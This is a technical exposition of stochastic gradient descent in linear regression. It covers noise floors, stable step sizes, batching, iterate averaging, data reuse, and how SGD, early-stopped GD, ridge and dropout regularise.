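Batch sampling does not cause this drift in a linear model with squared error. The gradient on one example is a multiple of its input xᵢ. Since H is the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ, a direction u with uᵀHu = 0 must satisfy xᵢᵀu = 0 for every training example. No example's gradient therefore has a component along u, so SGD never moves the parameters in that direction. For this reason, Zantedeschi and Muthuraman restrict their covariance analysis to the directions in which the loss has curvature. Injected noise usually has the same variance in every coordinate, so it also moves the parameters along the flat directions.

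Shrinking the step size limits the drift but does not pull the parameters back. In a flat direction, the total variance is s² times the sum of the squared step sizes, so with steps of 1/t and s² = 1 it stays below π²/6, or about 1.64, and the parameters converge to a random point. A penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² creates a pull because it adds λ to every eigenvalue of H. With λ = 0.01 and a constant η = 0.1, the variance in the flat direction levels off at 5.0. The penalty reduces the scatter, but it also moves the minimiser towards the origin.

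## Averaging over random inputs and label noise

In the example with a steep and a flat direction, the gradient noise had the same variance everywhere. But in SGD on real data, the noise in each gradient depends on the input, the error in its label and the current parameters. For least squares we can still average over all of these exactly. When a model has many parameters, random inputs raise the noise floor and sharply lower the largest stable step size.

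### The error recursion

Suppose every label is a linear function of its input plus an error:

y = xᵀθ⋆ + ε

The error ε has mean zero and variance σ² and is independent of x. At step t, one-pass SGD uses a fresh example (xₜ, yₜ), whose gradient for half the squared error is xₜ(xₜᵀθₜ₋₁ − yₜ). Write eₜ = θₜ − θ⋆ for the error in the parameters. Substituting the label into the update gives

eₜ = (I − ηxₜxₜᵀ)eₜ₋₁ + ηεₜxₜ

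Taking squared lengths gives

‖eₜ‖² = ‖eₜ₋₁‖² − 2η(xₜᵀeₜ₋₁)² + η²(xₜᵀeₜ₋₁)²‖xₜ‖² + 2ηεₜxₜᵀ(I − ηxₜxₜᵀ)eₜ₋₁ + η²εₜ²‖xₜ‖²

The order of averaging matters. First hold the past fixed, so that eₜ₋₁ is a constant vector. The new example is independent of the past, so xₜ and εₜ keep their usual distributions whatever eₜ₋₁ is. Averaging over εₜ then removes the fourth term, which is proportional to εₜ, and turns εₜ² into σ². Averaging over xₜ leaves

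E[‖eₜ‖² | past] = ‖eₜ₋₁‖² − 2ηeₜ₋₁ᵀHeₜ₋₁ + η²E[(xᵀeₜ₋₁)²‖x‖²] + η²σ² tr H

where the remaining expectation is over x alone. A last average, over the past, gives the expected squared distance.

The third term contains fourth moments of the inputs (expected products of four input entries), which H does not determine. Replacing xxᵀ by H before squaring would give η²‖Heₜ₋₁‖², which leaves out the noise from the inputs. This noise is multiplicative, unlike the additive noise from the label errors.

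A model with one parameter shows how much the fourth moment matters. Each of these inputs has E[x²] = 1:

| Input x | E[x⁴] | Largest stable step |
|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1 | 1 | 2 |
| standard Gaussian | 3 | 0.67 |
| ±10 with total probability 0.01, otherwise 0 | 100 | 0.02 |

Apart from the contribution of label noise, each step multiplies the expected squared error by 1 − 2η + η²E[x⁴], so the upper limit on the step size η is 2/E[x⁴]. In the last case, the rare large inputs make the parameter overshoot, although the average curvature is the same as in the other two cases.

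### The fourth-moment operator

Measuring the error in other norms requires the full matrix Cₜ = E[eₜeₜᵀ], since the expected squared M-norm is tr(MCₜ). The same order of averaging gives

Cₜ = Cₜ₋₁ − ηHCₜ₋₁ − ηCₜ₋₁H + η²F(Cₜ₋₁) + η²σ²H

with F(A) = E[(xᵀAx)xxᵀ]. The operator F takes a matrix A and returns another matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the sum of Aₖₗ E[xᵢxⱼxₖxₗ] over k and l. With additive noise alone, HCₜ₋₁H would stand in its place.

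Défossez and Bach (2014), in *Constant Step Size Least-Mean-Square*, used this operator to find how large a constant step can be. Their limit η_max satisfies

2/η_max = max over symmetric A of E[(xᵀAx)²]/tr(AHA)

They proved that the recursion contracts below this limit, and conjectured that SGD diverges from some starting points when the step size exceeds it. The limit is at most 2/tr H, whereas GD on the same loss is stable up to 2/λ_max. A model with many directions of similar curvature therefore needs much smaller steps under SGD than under GD.

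For Gaussian inputs with mean zero, each fourth moment is a sum of three products of entries of H. Meterez, Morwani and colleagues (2025), in *A Simplified Analysis of SGD for Linear Regression with Weight Averaging*, use this to show that

F(A) = 2HAH + tr(HA)H

They then follow only the expected squared error mᵢ along each eigenvector of H. With λᵢ for the eigenvalue, one step changes it to

(1 − 2ηλᵢ + 2η²λᵢ²)mᵢ + η²λᵢ(σ² + Σⱼ λⱼmⱼ)

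The sum over j is twice the excess loss, and it adds to the label variance σ². The model's prediction errors therefore act like extra label noise, and an error in one direction creates noise in all the others.

The noise in each direction is also proportional to λᵢ, so flat directions have less of it. In the earlier example with H = diag(1, 0.1) and η = 0.1, replacing the injected noise with Gaussian inputs and label errors of variance 1 gives steady-state values of mᵢ of 0.059 in the steep direction and 0.054 in the flat one. With injected noise of variance 1 in both coordinates, the flat direction had a variance of 0.50 and accounted for most of the floor.

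### Standard Gaussian inputs in d dimensions

Let the entries of x be d independent standard Gaussian variables, so that H = I. Turn the axes so that the current error lies along the first one. Then (xᵀe)²‖x‖² equals ‖e‖² times x₁²(x₁² + … + x_d²). Its average is (d + 2)‖e‖², because x₁⁴ averages 3 and each of the other d − 1 products averages 1. The expected squared distance therefore obeys

E‖eₜ‖² = (1 − 2η + η²(d + 2)) E‖eₜ₋₁‖² + η²σ²d

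and, if the factor in brackets is below 1, it settles at

ησ²d/(2 − η(d + 2))

The table compares this with the result of replacing xxᵀ by H, for d = 100 and η = 0.01.

| | Random inputs | Inputs replaced by their average |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error kept per step | 0.9902 | 0.9801 |
| Noise floor | 1.02σ² | 0.50σ² |
| Largest stable step | 0.0196 | 2 |

Ignoring the randomness of the inputs underestimates the floor by half and overstates the largest stable step size about a hundredfold. The squared error shrinks fastest at η = 1/(d + 2), about 0.0098, but even at that step size a tenfold reduction takes about 234 examples. Larger steps slow convergence and raise the floor.

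Tracking only the average parameters would hide the instability. At η = 0.03, which is above the limit, the mean error still shrinks by 3% per step. After 100 steps without label noise, the squared length of the mean error has fallen to 0.2% of its initial value, but the expected squared distance has grown to about 23 times its initial value.

### Batches of size b

Averaging the gradient over b fresh examples reduces the noise from both sources. The batch recursion of Meterez and colleagues gives, for H = I, a contraction factor of

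1 − 2η + η²(b + d + 1)/b

The floor becomes ησ²d/(2b − η(b + d + 1)), and the largest stable step becomes 2b/(b + d + 1). The last two columns of the table below show how fast SGD without label noise can reduce the squared distance by a factor of ten when the step size is chosen to suit the batch size.

| Batch size b | Largest stable step | Floor at η = 0.01 | Steps to cut the squared error tenfold | Examples used |
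|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0196 | 1.02σ² | 234 | 234 |
| 10 | 0.180 | 0.053σ² | 24.4 | 244 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.0051σ² | 3.3 | 335 |
| 1,000 | 1.82 | 0.0005σ² | 1.0 | 964 |

Increasing the batch size up to about 10 reduces the number of steps with almost no increase in the total number of examples used. By a batch size of 1,000, the noise is so small that most of the extra examples are wasted, because even exact gradients would not allow a step size above 2.

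*Parallelizing Stochastic Gradient Descent for Least Squares Regression* (Jain, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) derives a general threshold for this change. Let R² be the smallest number for which R²H − E[‖x‖²xxᵀ] is positive semidefinite. Speed-ups are nearly proportional to the batch size for batches up to 1 + R²/λ_max, which is 103 in this example. Past this threshold, a larger batch helps mainly when label noise, rather than the starting error, limits accuracy.

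### Bias and variance terms

The error recursion is linear, so we can split eₜ into two parts that use the same inputs. The first starts at e₀ and has no label noise, while the second starts at zero and receives all the label noise. Their expected squared lengths are the bias term and the variance term, respectively. In the Gaussian example, the bias term is multiplied by the contraction factor at every step, and the variance term rises from zero toward the floor.

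The bias term includes scatter from the random inputs, so this split differs from the earlier one into the mean and the scatter around it. After 234 steps with d = 100 and η = 0.01, the bias term is 10% of the initial squared distance, while the squared length of the mean error is less than 1%, so most of the bias term is scatter.

If the label error ε has mean zero at every input x, the cross term between the two parts vanishes, and adding the two terms gives the exact expected squared distance. The variance of ε may still depend on x. The sum may not be exact if the true relationship is not linear, because ε may then have a nonzero mean at a particular x, even though θ⋆ is the best linear fit and E[εx] = 0.

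Suppose x is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the label is always 1. The best model of the form θx has θ⋆ = 0.6, which leaves an error of 0.4 at x = 1 and −0.2 at x = 2. After one step with η = 0.1 from e₀ = 1, the bias term is 0.585 and the variance term is 0.0016. The cross term adds 0.012, so the expected squared distance is 0.5986. Starting from e₀ = −1 reverses the sign of the cross term, and the expected squared distance is 0.5746.

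However strongly ε depends on x, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the cross term:

E‖eₜ‖² ≤ (√bias + √variance)² ≤ 2(bias + variance)

The same bound holds in any M-norm and for averages of iterates. *Benign Overfitting of Constant-Stepsize SGD for Linear Regression* (2021) uses the tighter middle expression, and *Accelerating Stochastic Gradient Descent For Least Squares Regression* (2017) traces the factor-of-two version to Bach and Moulines, among others. In the example with e₀ = 1, the middle expression is 0.648 and the right-hand expression is 1.173, so the factor-of-two version can nearly double the bound when one term is much larger than the other.

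### Averaging the iterates

With a constant step size, the parameters keep moving around θ⋆, but their average over time can converge to it. Bach and Moulines (2013), in *Non-strongly-convex smooth stochastic approximation with convergence rate O(1/n)*, proved that for least squares, averaging all the iterates of constant-step SGD brings the expected excess loss down at a rate of 1/n. Their bound needs no minimum curvature. With η = 1/(4R²), where R² is the constant from the batch-size threshold, it is

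(2/n)(σ√d + R‖e₀‖)²

where the σ in the bound also covers label errors that depend on the input. In their simulations with 20 parameters, the excess loss of the last iterate levelled off at a value proportional to the step size, while that of the average kept falling like 1/n at every step size they tried.

To see why averaging works, add up the updates eₜ − eₜ₋₁ = −ηHeₜ₋₁ − ηξₜ over n steps and solve for the average error ē:

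ē = H⁻¹(e₀ − eₙ)/(ηn) − H⁻¹(ξ₁ + … + ξₙ)/n

The step size has cancelled from the noise term, which is now a plain average of n uncorrelated noises. If the gradient-noise covariance is σ²H, the expected squared H-norm of this term is tr(H⁻¹σ²H)/n = dσ²/n. The starting error contributes e₀ᵀH⁻¹e₀/(η²n²).

Défossez and Bach derive the same two leading terms for small steps and exact corrections for larger steps. For standard Gaussian inputs, the corrections multiply both terms by (2 − η)/(2 − η(d + 2)). The table uses d = 100, σ² = 1 and an initial squared distance of 100.

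| Examples n | Step size | Bias term | Variance term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.05 | 0.010 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.000002 | 0.00020 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.00011 | 0.00011 |

At 10,000 examples, the larger step is far better because the starting point still strongly affects the result with the smaller step. At a million examples, the totals are almost equal. The variance term at η = 0.01 is about twice dσ²/n because the random inputs double the effective noise. Only smaller steps bring it close to dσ²/n. Without averaging, the expected squared distance at η = 0.01 would stay at 1.02 however long SGD ran.

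Défossez and Bach checked the expansion on synthetic Gaussian data with 25 parameters. Raising the step size tenfold cut the bias term a hundredfold and barely changed the variance term, as predicted.

Sampling examples with probability proportional to ‖x‖², and reweighting them so that the loss stays the same, raises SGD's largest stable step to 2/tr H. For the one-parameter input that is usually 0 and occasionally ±10, the limit rises from 0.02 to 2. In the reported experiments, the larger steps commonly cut the bias term by a factor of 100 or 400. The best sampling scheme for the variance term could at most halve that term.

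Averaging from the start also lets the early iterates influence the final average. Jain and colleagues analyse tail averaging, which discards the first s iterates. In their bound, the starting error shrinks exponentially with s, and the variance term stays within a constant factor of the best achievable rate.

Random inputs can move error from steep directions into very flat ones. *Settling the Burn-in Gap* (Zhao, Li and Gu, 2026) gives an example with two parameters, Gaussian inputs and no label noise, in which the starting error lies entirely in the steep direction. Each update moves the parameters along a random input, which puts some error into the flat direction. That error decays too slowly to disappear before averaging begins, and after averaging N iterates the excess loss is at least of order 1/(ηN²). An earlier lower bound in *Benign Overfitting of Constant-Stepsize SGD for Linear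 Regression* left out this transfer and was exponentially small in this example. The upper and lower bounds in *Settling the Burn-in Gap* match up to constants, under a condition that limits how much error the inputs pass between directions.

All these results rely on the loss being quadratic. When Bach and Moulines ran averaged SGD with a constant step on logistic regression, the average converged to a point other than the minimiser, with an error proportional to η².

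### Label noise that varies with the input

If the size of the label error depends on x, the additive noise has covariance Σ = E[ε²xxᵀ], which need not be a multiple of H. The best achievable variance term then changes from dσ²/n to tr(H⁻¹Σ)/n. Jain and colleagues show that reaching this rate, even to within a constant factor, can require much smaller steps.

In their example with d Gaussian inputs, H has one eigenvalue of 1 and d − 1 eigenvalues of 1/d. Most of the label noise acts in the steep direction, and tr(H⁻¹Σ) is only 2. Large steps make the parameters scatter widely in that direction. The resulting prediction errors act as label noise in all d directions, adding roughly ηd/2 to the 2 when η is small. To keep the optimal rate, η can be at most about 4/d. For d = 100 the exact limit is 0.039, compared with 0.97 under the standard assumption that label noise is independent of the input.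 A step size that works well under that assumption can therefore be about 25 times too large when the noise depends on the input in this way.

### Averages over all data, given inputs, or with high probability

The expectations so far average over inputs, label errors and the order of the examples. Someone with a particular dataset may prefer to hold its inputs fixed and average only over the label errors and the order. A high-probability bound, unlike an expectation, gives a level that the error rarely exceeds.

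These can differ greatly. Suppose a model with one parameter has two training examples with standard Gaussian inputs. Given the inputs, the expected squared distance from θ̂ to θ⋆ is

σ²/(x₁² + x₂²)

For a fixed pair of inputs, the squared distance averaged over label noise is at most 10σ² for about 95% of input pairs. Its average over all input pairs is infinite, because both inputs are occasionally close to zero. A bound that holds with 95% probability over the inputs therefore does not bound the full expectation. When the expectation is finite, Markov's inequality gives only a weak guarantee that the squared distance exceeds 100 times its expectation at most 1% of the time.

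For averaged SGD on bounded inputs, Bach and Moulines improve on this guarantee by taking smaller steps. At the largest step their high-probability theorem allows, the bound that holds with 99% probability is 50 times a fixed constant divided by n. Halving the step reduces the factor of 50 to 10.

Published results often mix the three kinds of average. *Risk Bounds of Multi-Pass SGD for Least Squares in the Interpolation Regime* (Zou, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives bounds that hold with high probability over the inputs and on average over the label errors and SGD's random choices. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2026) compares bounds for GD that average over labels given the inputs with bounds for one-pass SGD that average over everything. This is reasonable because the paper compares how fast errors fall with sample size, but it would not justify comparing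 two error figures for a single dataset.

### One pass over fresh data or many over the same data

Averaging over a fresh example is not valid when SGD reuses an example. The current parameters then depend on that example's label error, so the error no longer averages to zero given the past updates.

In the four-label problem, every input is 1 and the recorded labels average 1, although the target is 0. With steps of 1/t, the parameter is the average of the labels drawn so far. If every label is new, the parameter's expected squared distance from the target is σ²/t, which goes to zero. If SGD keeps drawing from the four recorded labels, the parameter and its squared distance from the target both converge to 1, because more steps average out the randomness of the draws but not the errors in the recorded labels.

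For a fixed dataset, the recursion still holds around the training minimiser θ̂ if SGD draws each example independently with replacement. The average of xᵢxᵢᵀ over the training inputs replaces H, and the training residual yᵢ − xᵢᵀθ̂ replaces the label error. Défossez and Bach point out that their bounds then apply to the training error, not the error on new data.

If the model can fit all the training labels exactly, SGD started from zero with a suitable constant step converges to the exact fit with the smallest norm, as GD does. Zou and colleagues show that before convergence, SGD's expected excess loss on new data equals GD's at the same step plus a positive fluctuation error. This is an instance of the earlier result that zero-mean noise cannot help on a quadratic. SGD can still require less computation. When the eigenvalues of H fall like 1/i², the bounds from Zou and colleagues imply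 that SGD needs about √n times as many steps as GD but √n times fewer gradient evaluations, up to logarithmic factors.

That comparison holds the dataset fixed, so it does not show whether GD on a dataset is better than a single pass of SGD through it. Averaged over datasets, one-pass SGD follows the path of GD on the expected loss, while GD on a dataset uses the training loss, so the two methods have different means. Wu and colleagues prove that neither method is always better. With the best stopping time, GD can have a smaller error than one-pass SGD by a factor that grows as a power of the sample size n, but on other problems SGD has that advantage. If the eigenvalues of H decay quickly and without large gaps, GD's error is at most a constant factor larger than SGD's.

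Repeated passes over the data help most when one pass leaves much of the starting error. In *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse*, Lin, Wu and Bartlett (2025) study a problem with eigenvalues i^(−a), in which the i-th direction contributes i^(−b) to the initial squared H-norm, with a ≥ b > 1. For a large enough model and up to logarithmic factors, the starting error that remains after L steps on N examples is of order L^((1−b)/a), and the error from label noise is of order L^(1/a)/N. Longer training reduces the starting error but increases the error from label noise, and the two balance at L = N^(a/b).

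Reused examples are about as useful as new ones until training reaches the balance. With a = 2, b = 1.5 and a million examples, this takes about 100 passes. The excess loss falls from order N^(−1/4) after one pass to order N^(−1/3), or from about 0.03 to 0.01 ignoring constants.

If all directions have substantial curvature, reusing examples stops helping much sooner. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compares K passes over N examples with one pass over a larger dataset, each with the last iterate and the best constant step. When K is much smaller than log N, the K passes do about as well as one pass over almost K times as many examples. When K is much larger than log N, the expected excess loss levels off at σ²d/(2N), the error due to noise in the recorded labels. If all the curvatures are also equal, the K passes then only match one pass over a dataset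 about (ln N)/4 times as large, or about 3.5 times for a million examples.

Much of this gain comes from removing the scatter of the last iterate. Averaging the iterates of a single pass also removes most of that scatter and brings the variance part of the excess loss close to the same σ²d/(2N). Yan and colleagues also note that the log N factor depends on the step size being constant, and that with decaying steps the gain from reuse is at most a constant proportional to the condition number.

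Their proof also requires K to be at most of order N^0.1. This bound exceeds ln N only beyond about 10¹⁵ examples, so the levelling-off they prove applies to enormous datasets, though they say the exponent may not be tight. Their experiments give more direct evidence at practical sizes. When they trained language models with up to 200 billion repeated tokens, the number of useful passes grew in proportion to log N. This contradicts an earlier rule of thumb that about four passes are nearly as good as fresh data, whatever the dataset's size.

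*High-dimensional limit of one-pass SGD on least squares* (2023) reports simulations in which repeated passes over the data gave much better results than a single pass for small datasets, but similar and always slightly worse results for large ones.

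## When noise regularises linear regression and when it does not

If a run of SGD predicts better than the exact fit to the training data, the noise may have helped, or the run may have ended before the parameters reached that fit. In linear regression we can separate the two effects by comparing SGD with noiseless GD stopped at the same step.

### Early stopping and ridge regression

Ridge regression adds the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the squared-error loss. Along an eigenvector of the training curvature matrix with curvature h, the ridge solution is h/(h + λ) times the training minimiser. GD started from zero reaches 1 − (1 − ηh)ᵗ times the minimiser after t steps. In very flat directions, the GD factor is about ηht and the ridge factor is about h/λ, so the two agree if λ = 1/(ηt). The table compares them for η = 0.1 and t = 100, which gives λ = 0.1.

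| Curvature h | Fraction reached by GD | Fraction reached by ridge | Ridge penalty that would match GD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99997 | 0.91 | 0.00003 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.058 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.095 |

Stopped GD therefore behaves like ridge regression with a penalty that weakens as the curvature rises. Both methods limit the fit in flat directions, but GD fits the steep ones almost completely.

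To see how this affects the error, hold the inputs fixed and average over label noise of variance σ². If a method reaches a fraction f in some direction, where the target parameter is θ⋆, that direction contributes

h(1 − f)²θ⋆² + f²σ²/n

to the squared H-norm distance from the target. For small steps GD leaves a fraction e^(−h/λ) unlearned, which is always less than the λ/(h + λ) that ridge leaves, so its first term is smaller. Its f is at most 1.30 times that of ridge, so its second term is at most 1.69 times as large. The total error of GD is then at most 1.69 times that of ridge, whatever the target.

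GD can also be much better than ridge. Suppose one direction has curvature 1 and a target of 1, a hundred others have curvature 0.01 and a target of 0, and σ²/n = 0.001. The exact fit has an error of 0.101. The best ridge penalty reduces this to 0.0059, and stopping GD at the best time reduces it to 0.0013. Ridge needs a large penalty to keep label noise out of the flat directions, but that penalty also shrinks the one parameter whose target isn't zero.

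### Effective regularisation and effective dimension

With random inputs, the error on new data depends on the curvature matrix of the expected loss, whose eigenvectors differ from those of the training loss's curvature matrix. Wu and colleagues note that Ali and others obtained the factor of 1.69 in this setting too, in 2019, but only on average over targets with no preferred direction. The theorem by Wu and colleagues allows targets that favour some directions.

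They assume that labels are linear in the inputs plus noise, that the inputs have independent, thin-tailed coordinates once rescaled, and that the signal is at most a constant factor stronger than the label noise. The number of parameters may be infinite. Let h₁ ≥ h₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of H, now the curvature matrix of the expected loss. The effective regularisation of ridge is

λ̃ = λ + (1/n) Σᵢ₍ᵢ>ₖ₎ hᵢ

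where k is roughly the number of eigenvalues above λ̃. The sum appears because a model with many flat directions can use them to fit individual training labels, which leaves less of each label for the steep directions to explain. The effective dimension is

D = k + Σᵢ₍ᵢ>ₖ₎ (hᵢ/λ̃)²

Each steep direction counts as one parameter and each flat direction as a fraction of one. If hᵢ = 1/i², n = 10,000 and λ = 0.0001, then the number of steep directions, k, is about 100, and the flat directions together count as about 33 more. Label noise therefore adds about as much error as it would in an ordinary regression with 133 parameters, even though the model has infinitely many.

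When D is well below n, the expected squared H-norm distance of the ridge solution from θ⋆ is, up to constant factors,

λ̃² Σᵢ₍ᵢ≤ₖ₎ θ⋆ᵢ²/hᵢ + Σᵢ₍ᵢ>ₖ₎ hᵢθ⋆ᵢ² + σ²D/n

The first term comes from shrinking the steep directions, the second from parts of the target in directions too flat to learn, and the third from label noise. Wu and colleagues prove that GD satisfies the same upper bound with 1/(ηt) in place of λ. The key step is showing that the ridge penalty matching GD (last column of the table above) never exceeds 2/(ηt) in any direction. So for every ridge penalty, GD has a stopping time at which its error is at most a constant factor larger than that of ridge regression. The guarantee holds with high probability over the inputs, and its constant may exceed 1.69.

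Ridge has no such guarantee relative to GD. The next table gives worst-case rates for eigenvalues 1/i², with each method optimally tuned and logarithmic factors ignored. A larger r means the target lies more in the steep directions.

| r | Ridge | One-pass SGD | GD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | n^(−1/3) | n^(−1/4) | n^(−1/3) |
| 1/2 | n^(−2/3) | n^(−2/3) | n^(−2/3) |
| 2 | n^(−4/5) | n^(−8/9) | n^(−8/9) |

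Ridge falls behind GD when r = 2 because its remaining error in steep directions shrinks only in proportion to the penalty, while GD's shrinks exponentially with t. The gap is modest at ordinary sample sizes. At a million examples, ridge's rate of n^(−4/5) and GD's rate of n^(−8/9) differ by a factor of about 3.4, ignoring constants. One-pass SGD falls behind when r = 1/8 because one pass has too few steps to learn the flat directions.

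### Noise from repeated passes

Stopped GD regularises without any noise, so the question is whether the noise in SGD adds anything useful. Paquette, Paquette and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Implicit Regularization or Implicit Conditioning?* for least squares with many parameters and many examples. Their SGD samples one training example at a time, with replacement, and makes multiple passes over the data. They approximated SGD by a continuous random process with matching noise, and proved that the process's training loss and expected loss on new data stay close to SGD's throughout training.

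The mean of this process follows gradient flow, which is GD with infinitely small steps. By the mean-plus-variance identity, the noise can only raise the expected loss on new data, so SGD overfits whenever gradient flow does. This remains true if the new data come from a different distribution than the training data, provided the loss is still a convex quadratic.

Paquette and colleagues also calculate the size of the damage. With a constant step size, more examples than parameters and no ridge penalty, the noise eventually adds

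½ηL∞ tr(H_new), where L∞ = L(θ̂)/(1 − ½η tr H)

to the expected loss on new data. Here H is the training curvature matrix, H_new is its counterpart for new data, and L∞ is the training loss at which SGD levels off. If both traces are 1 and the lowest training loss is 0.01, a step size of 1 adds 0.01, and a step size of 0.1 adds about 0.0005. Like the noise floor in parameter distance, this extra loss vanishes with suitably decaying steps or an exact fit to every training label. In experiments on image data with 6,000 random features, single runs of SGD closely followed the predicted loss curves.

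SGD's advantage in this setting is speed. The number of passes it needs depends on the ratio of the average curvature to the smallest, where the average is the trace of the summed loss's curvature matrix divided by n. For GD with well-tuned momentum, which reuses part of the previous step, the number depends on the square root of the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. If the average is 1, the smallest is 0.1 and the largest is 1,000, these two quantities are 10 and 100, so SGD needs about a tenth as many passes. If the largest is only 4, they are 10 and 6.3, and momentum GD is faster. Common image datasets have a few very large curvatures, which favours SGD.

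Paquette and colleagues point out that if SGD and another method have the same limited computing budget, SGD may reach a lower loss on new data because it has made more progress. An experimenter who compares them only at that point could mistake SGD's speed for regularisation. Paquette and colleagues prove their result only for quadratic losses and leave open whether noise helps on non-convex ones.

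*The Benefits of Implicit Regularization from SGD in Least Squares Problems* (2021) compares ridge regression with averaged one-pass SGD that uses a tuned constant step and no penalty. On a broad class of problems, SGD predicts at least as well as ridge when given logarithmically more examples, and on some of them the best-tuned ridge needs quadratically more examples than SGD. These results don't isolate the effect of the noise, because the comparison is with ridge and not with noiseless GD. In the SGD bounds that Wu and colleagues use, (ln n)/(ηn) acts like a ridge penalty, and it depends on the step size η and the number of examples n. The regularisation comes from the limited total length of the steps, and the randomness adds error.

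### An example in which one pass of SGD beats GD

Although noise around the GD path cannot help, one-pass SGD can follow a better path. Wu and colleagues prove this with a problem in which d is at least n² and

θ⋆ = (n^0.45, 0, …, 0), H = diag(n^(−0.9), 1/d, …, 1/d)

The signal lies entirely in the single steep direction and has squared H-norm n^(−0.9) × n^0.9 = 1. Even without label noise, GD provably has an expected error of at least order n^(−0.2) at every stopping time, while one-pass SGD achieves order (ln n)/n.

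To see why GD does badly, consider Gaussian inputs. The flat coordinates of each input have a total squared length of about 1, and because d is so large, the flat parts of different training inputs are almost orthogonal. GD can therefore correct its error on one training label using that input's flat part, with almost no effect on the others. A correction of size r adds about r² to the squared length of the parameters. GD started from zero converges to the exact fit with the smallest norm, so it ends at the value of θ₁ that minimises

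θ₁² + Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ₁θ₁)²

This is ridge regression on one parameter with λ = 1/n, but with no explicit penalty. Since the curvature is n^(−0.9), a fraction 1/(1 + n^0.1) of the target remains unlearned, and squaring that fraction gives the error of order n^(−0.2). Stopping earlier would leave more of the target unlearned.

One-pass SGD also makes corrections in the flat directions, but they hardly affect its prediction on the next example, whose flat part is almost orthogonal to all the earlier ones. The error on that example still reflects the error in θ₁, so SGD keeps improving θ₁. After n examples with step size η, the unlearned fraction is about e^(−ηn^0.1). With a million examples, d = 10¹² and η = 1, the recursion for Gaussian inputs gives:

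| Method | Fraction of the signal parameter unlearned | Squared H-norm error |
|---|---|---|
| GD, run to convergence | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| One-pass SGD | 0.019 | 0.00035 |

Label noise of variance 1 would add only about 0.000003 to the SGD error.

The theorem uses smaller steps, which start near ¼ and halve after every n/ln n examples. With those steps, the same calculation gives SGD a smaller error than GD only when n reaches about 10³⁰, whereas with a larger step the advantage appears at a million examples.

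The advantage comes from using fresh examples. Adding random numbers to the GD updates, or drawing repeatedly with replacement from the stored dataset, leaves the mean path equal to that of GD, so the error would still be at least 0.040. Wu and colleagues distinguish these cases from going through a shuffled dataset one example at a time. The first pass is then exactly one-pass SGD, so a trainer who stops at the best time can do at least as well as one-pass SGD. The identity requires the gradient noise to have mean zero given the past, but this fails within that pass because examples already used cannot come up again.

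With a well-chosen stopping time, GD's error stays within a constant factor of one-pass SGD's when the flat directions cannot absorb so much of the labels. The exact condition is that for some constant C and every level μ below h₁,

(1/μ) Σ₍hᵢ<μ₎ hᵢ ≤ C × (number of eigenvalues above μ)

For hᵢ = 1/i² and μ = 0.0001, the small eigenvalues sum to about 0.01, so the left side is about 100, which is also roughly the number of eigenvalues that exceed μ. All power laws i^(−a) with a > 1 satisfy the condition, as do exponentially decaying eigenvalues. The example above fails it because at μ = 2/d the left side is about d/2 while only one eigenvalue exceeds μ. Eigenvalues of the form 1/(i (ln i)ᵃ) also fail because they decay too slowly.

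The condition restricts only the inputs, so the target may lie in any direction. GD can also be much better, as in the r = 1/8 row of the earlier table.

### How dropout shrinks the solution

Dropout changes the average update, so it can regularise in a way that zero-mean gradient noise cannot. In a linear model, each training step keeps each parameter with probability p and sets it to zero otherwise, and computes the gradient with the parameters that remain. If D is the diagonal matrix of these zeros and ones, the loss at one step is (1/2n)‖y − XDθ‖², where the rows of X are the training inputs. Its average over masks is

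(1/2n)‖y − pXθ‖² + ½p(1 − p) Σⱼ Hⱼⱼθⱼ²

where Hⱼⱼ is the average squared value of input j in the training data. The penalty is half the variance that the masks create in the predictions. A trainer can reduce this variance only by shrinking the parameters.

Only a fraction p of the parameters is active on average during training, so practitioners commonly multiply the trained parameters θ by p before using the full model. In terms of the rescaled parameters pθ, the penalty is a ridge penalty with weight (1/p − 1)Hⱼⱼ on parameter j. In the four-label problem, p = 0.6 gives a weight of 2/3, which moves the solution from 1 to 0.6.

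*Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) describes dropout in linear regression as ridge regression after normalising each column of inputs. Unlike an ordinary ridge penalty, the dropout penalty does not depend on the units of the inputs.

The shrinkage need not improve the estimate. *Dropout Regularization Versus ℓ2-Penalization in the Linear Model* (Clara, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2024) discusses orthogonal inputs, where the rescaled solution is p times the least-squares solution. If p is fixed, this factor stays the same as the dataset grows, so the estimate cannot converge to a nonzero target. A ridge penalty λ, by contrast, can shrink with more data.

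### Extra variance around the dropout solution

The averaged loss describes where dropout training settles on average, but each step uses a new mask. Suppose two inputs each have an average square of 1 and an average product of 0.5, and the least-squares solution is (1, 1). With p = ½, the averaged loss has its minimum at (1.2, 1.2), or (0.6, 0.6) after rescaling. At this minimum, a GD step with dropout changes the parameters as follows:

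| Parameters kept | Probability | Change |
|---|---|---|
| both | ¼ | (−0.3η, −0.3η) |
| first only | ¼ | (0.3η, 0) |
| second only | ¼ | (0, 0.3η) |
| neither | ¼ | (0, 0) |

At the minimum, the changes average to zero, but most masks still move the parameters. Two correlated inputs partly duplicate each other, so the best parameter for one depends on whether the other is present. The expected squared distance from (1.2, 1.2) levels off at 0.0089 for η = 0.1 and at 0.00084 for η = 0.01. If the inputs were uncorrelated, every change at the minimum would be zero, and the expected squared distance would level off at zero.

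Clara and colleagues prove the general result for full-gradient training on fixed inputs. If XᵀX is invertible, each input has a nonzero inner product with at least one other, and the constant step size is small enough, then the iterates keep more variance than the penalised solution in every direction. The excess is at least proportional to the step size. Earlier accounts that equated dropout with ridge regression were based only on the averaged loss, which does not include this variance. Averaging the iterates removes the excess variance, and the expected squared distance of the average from the penalised solution then falls like 1/k after k steps.

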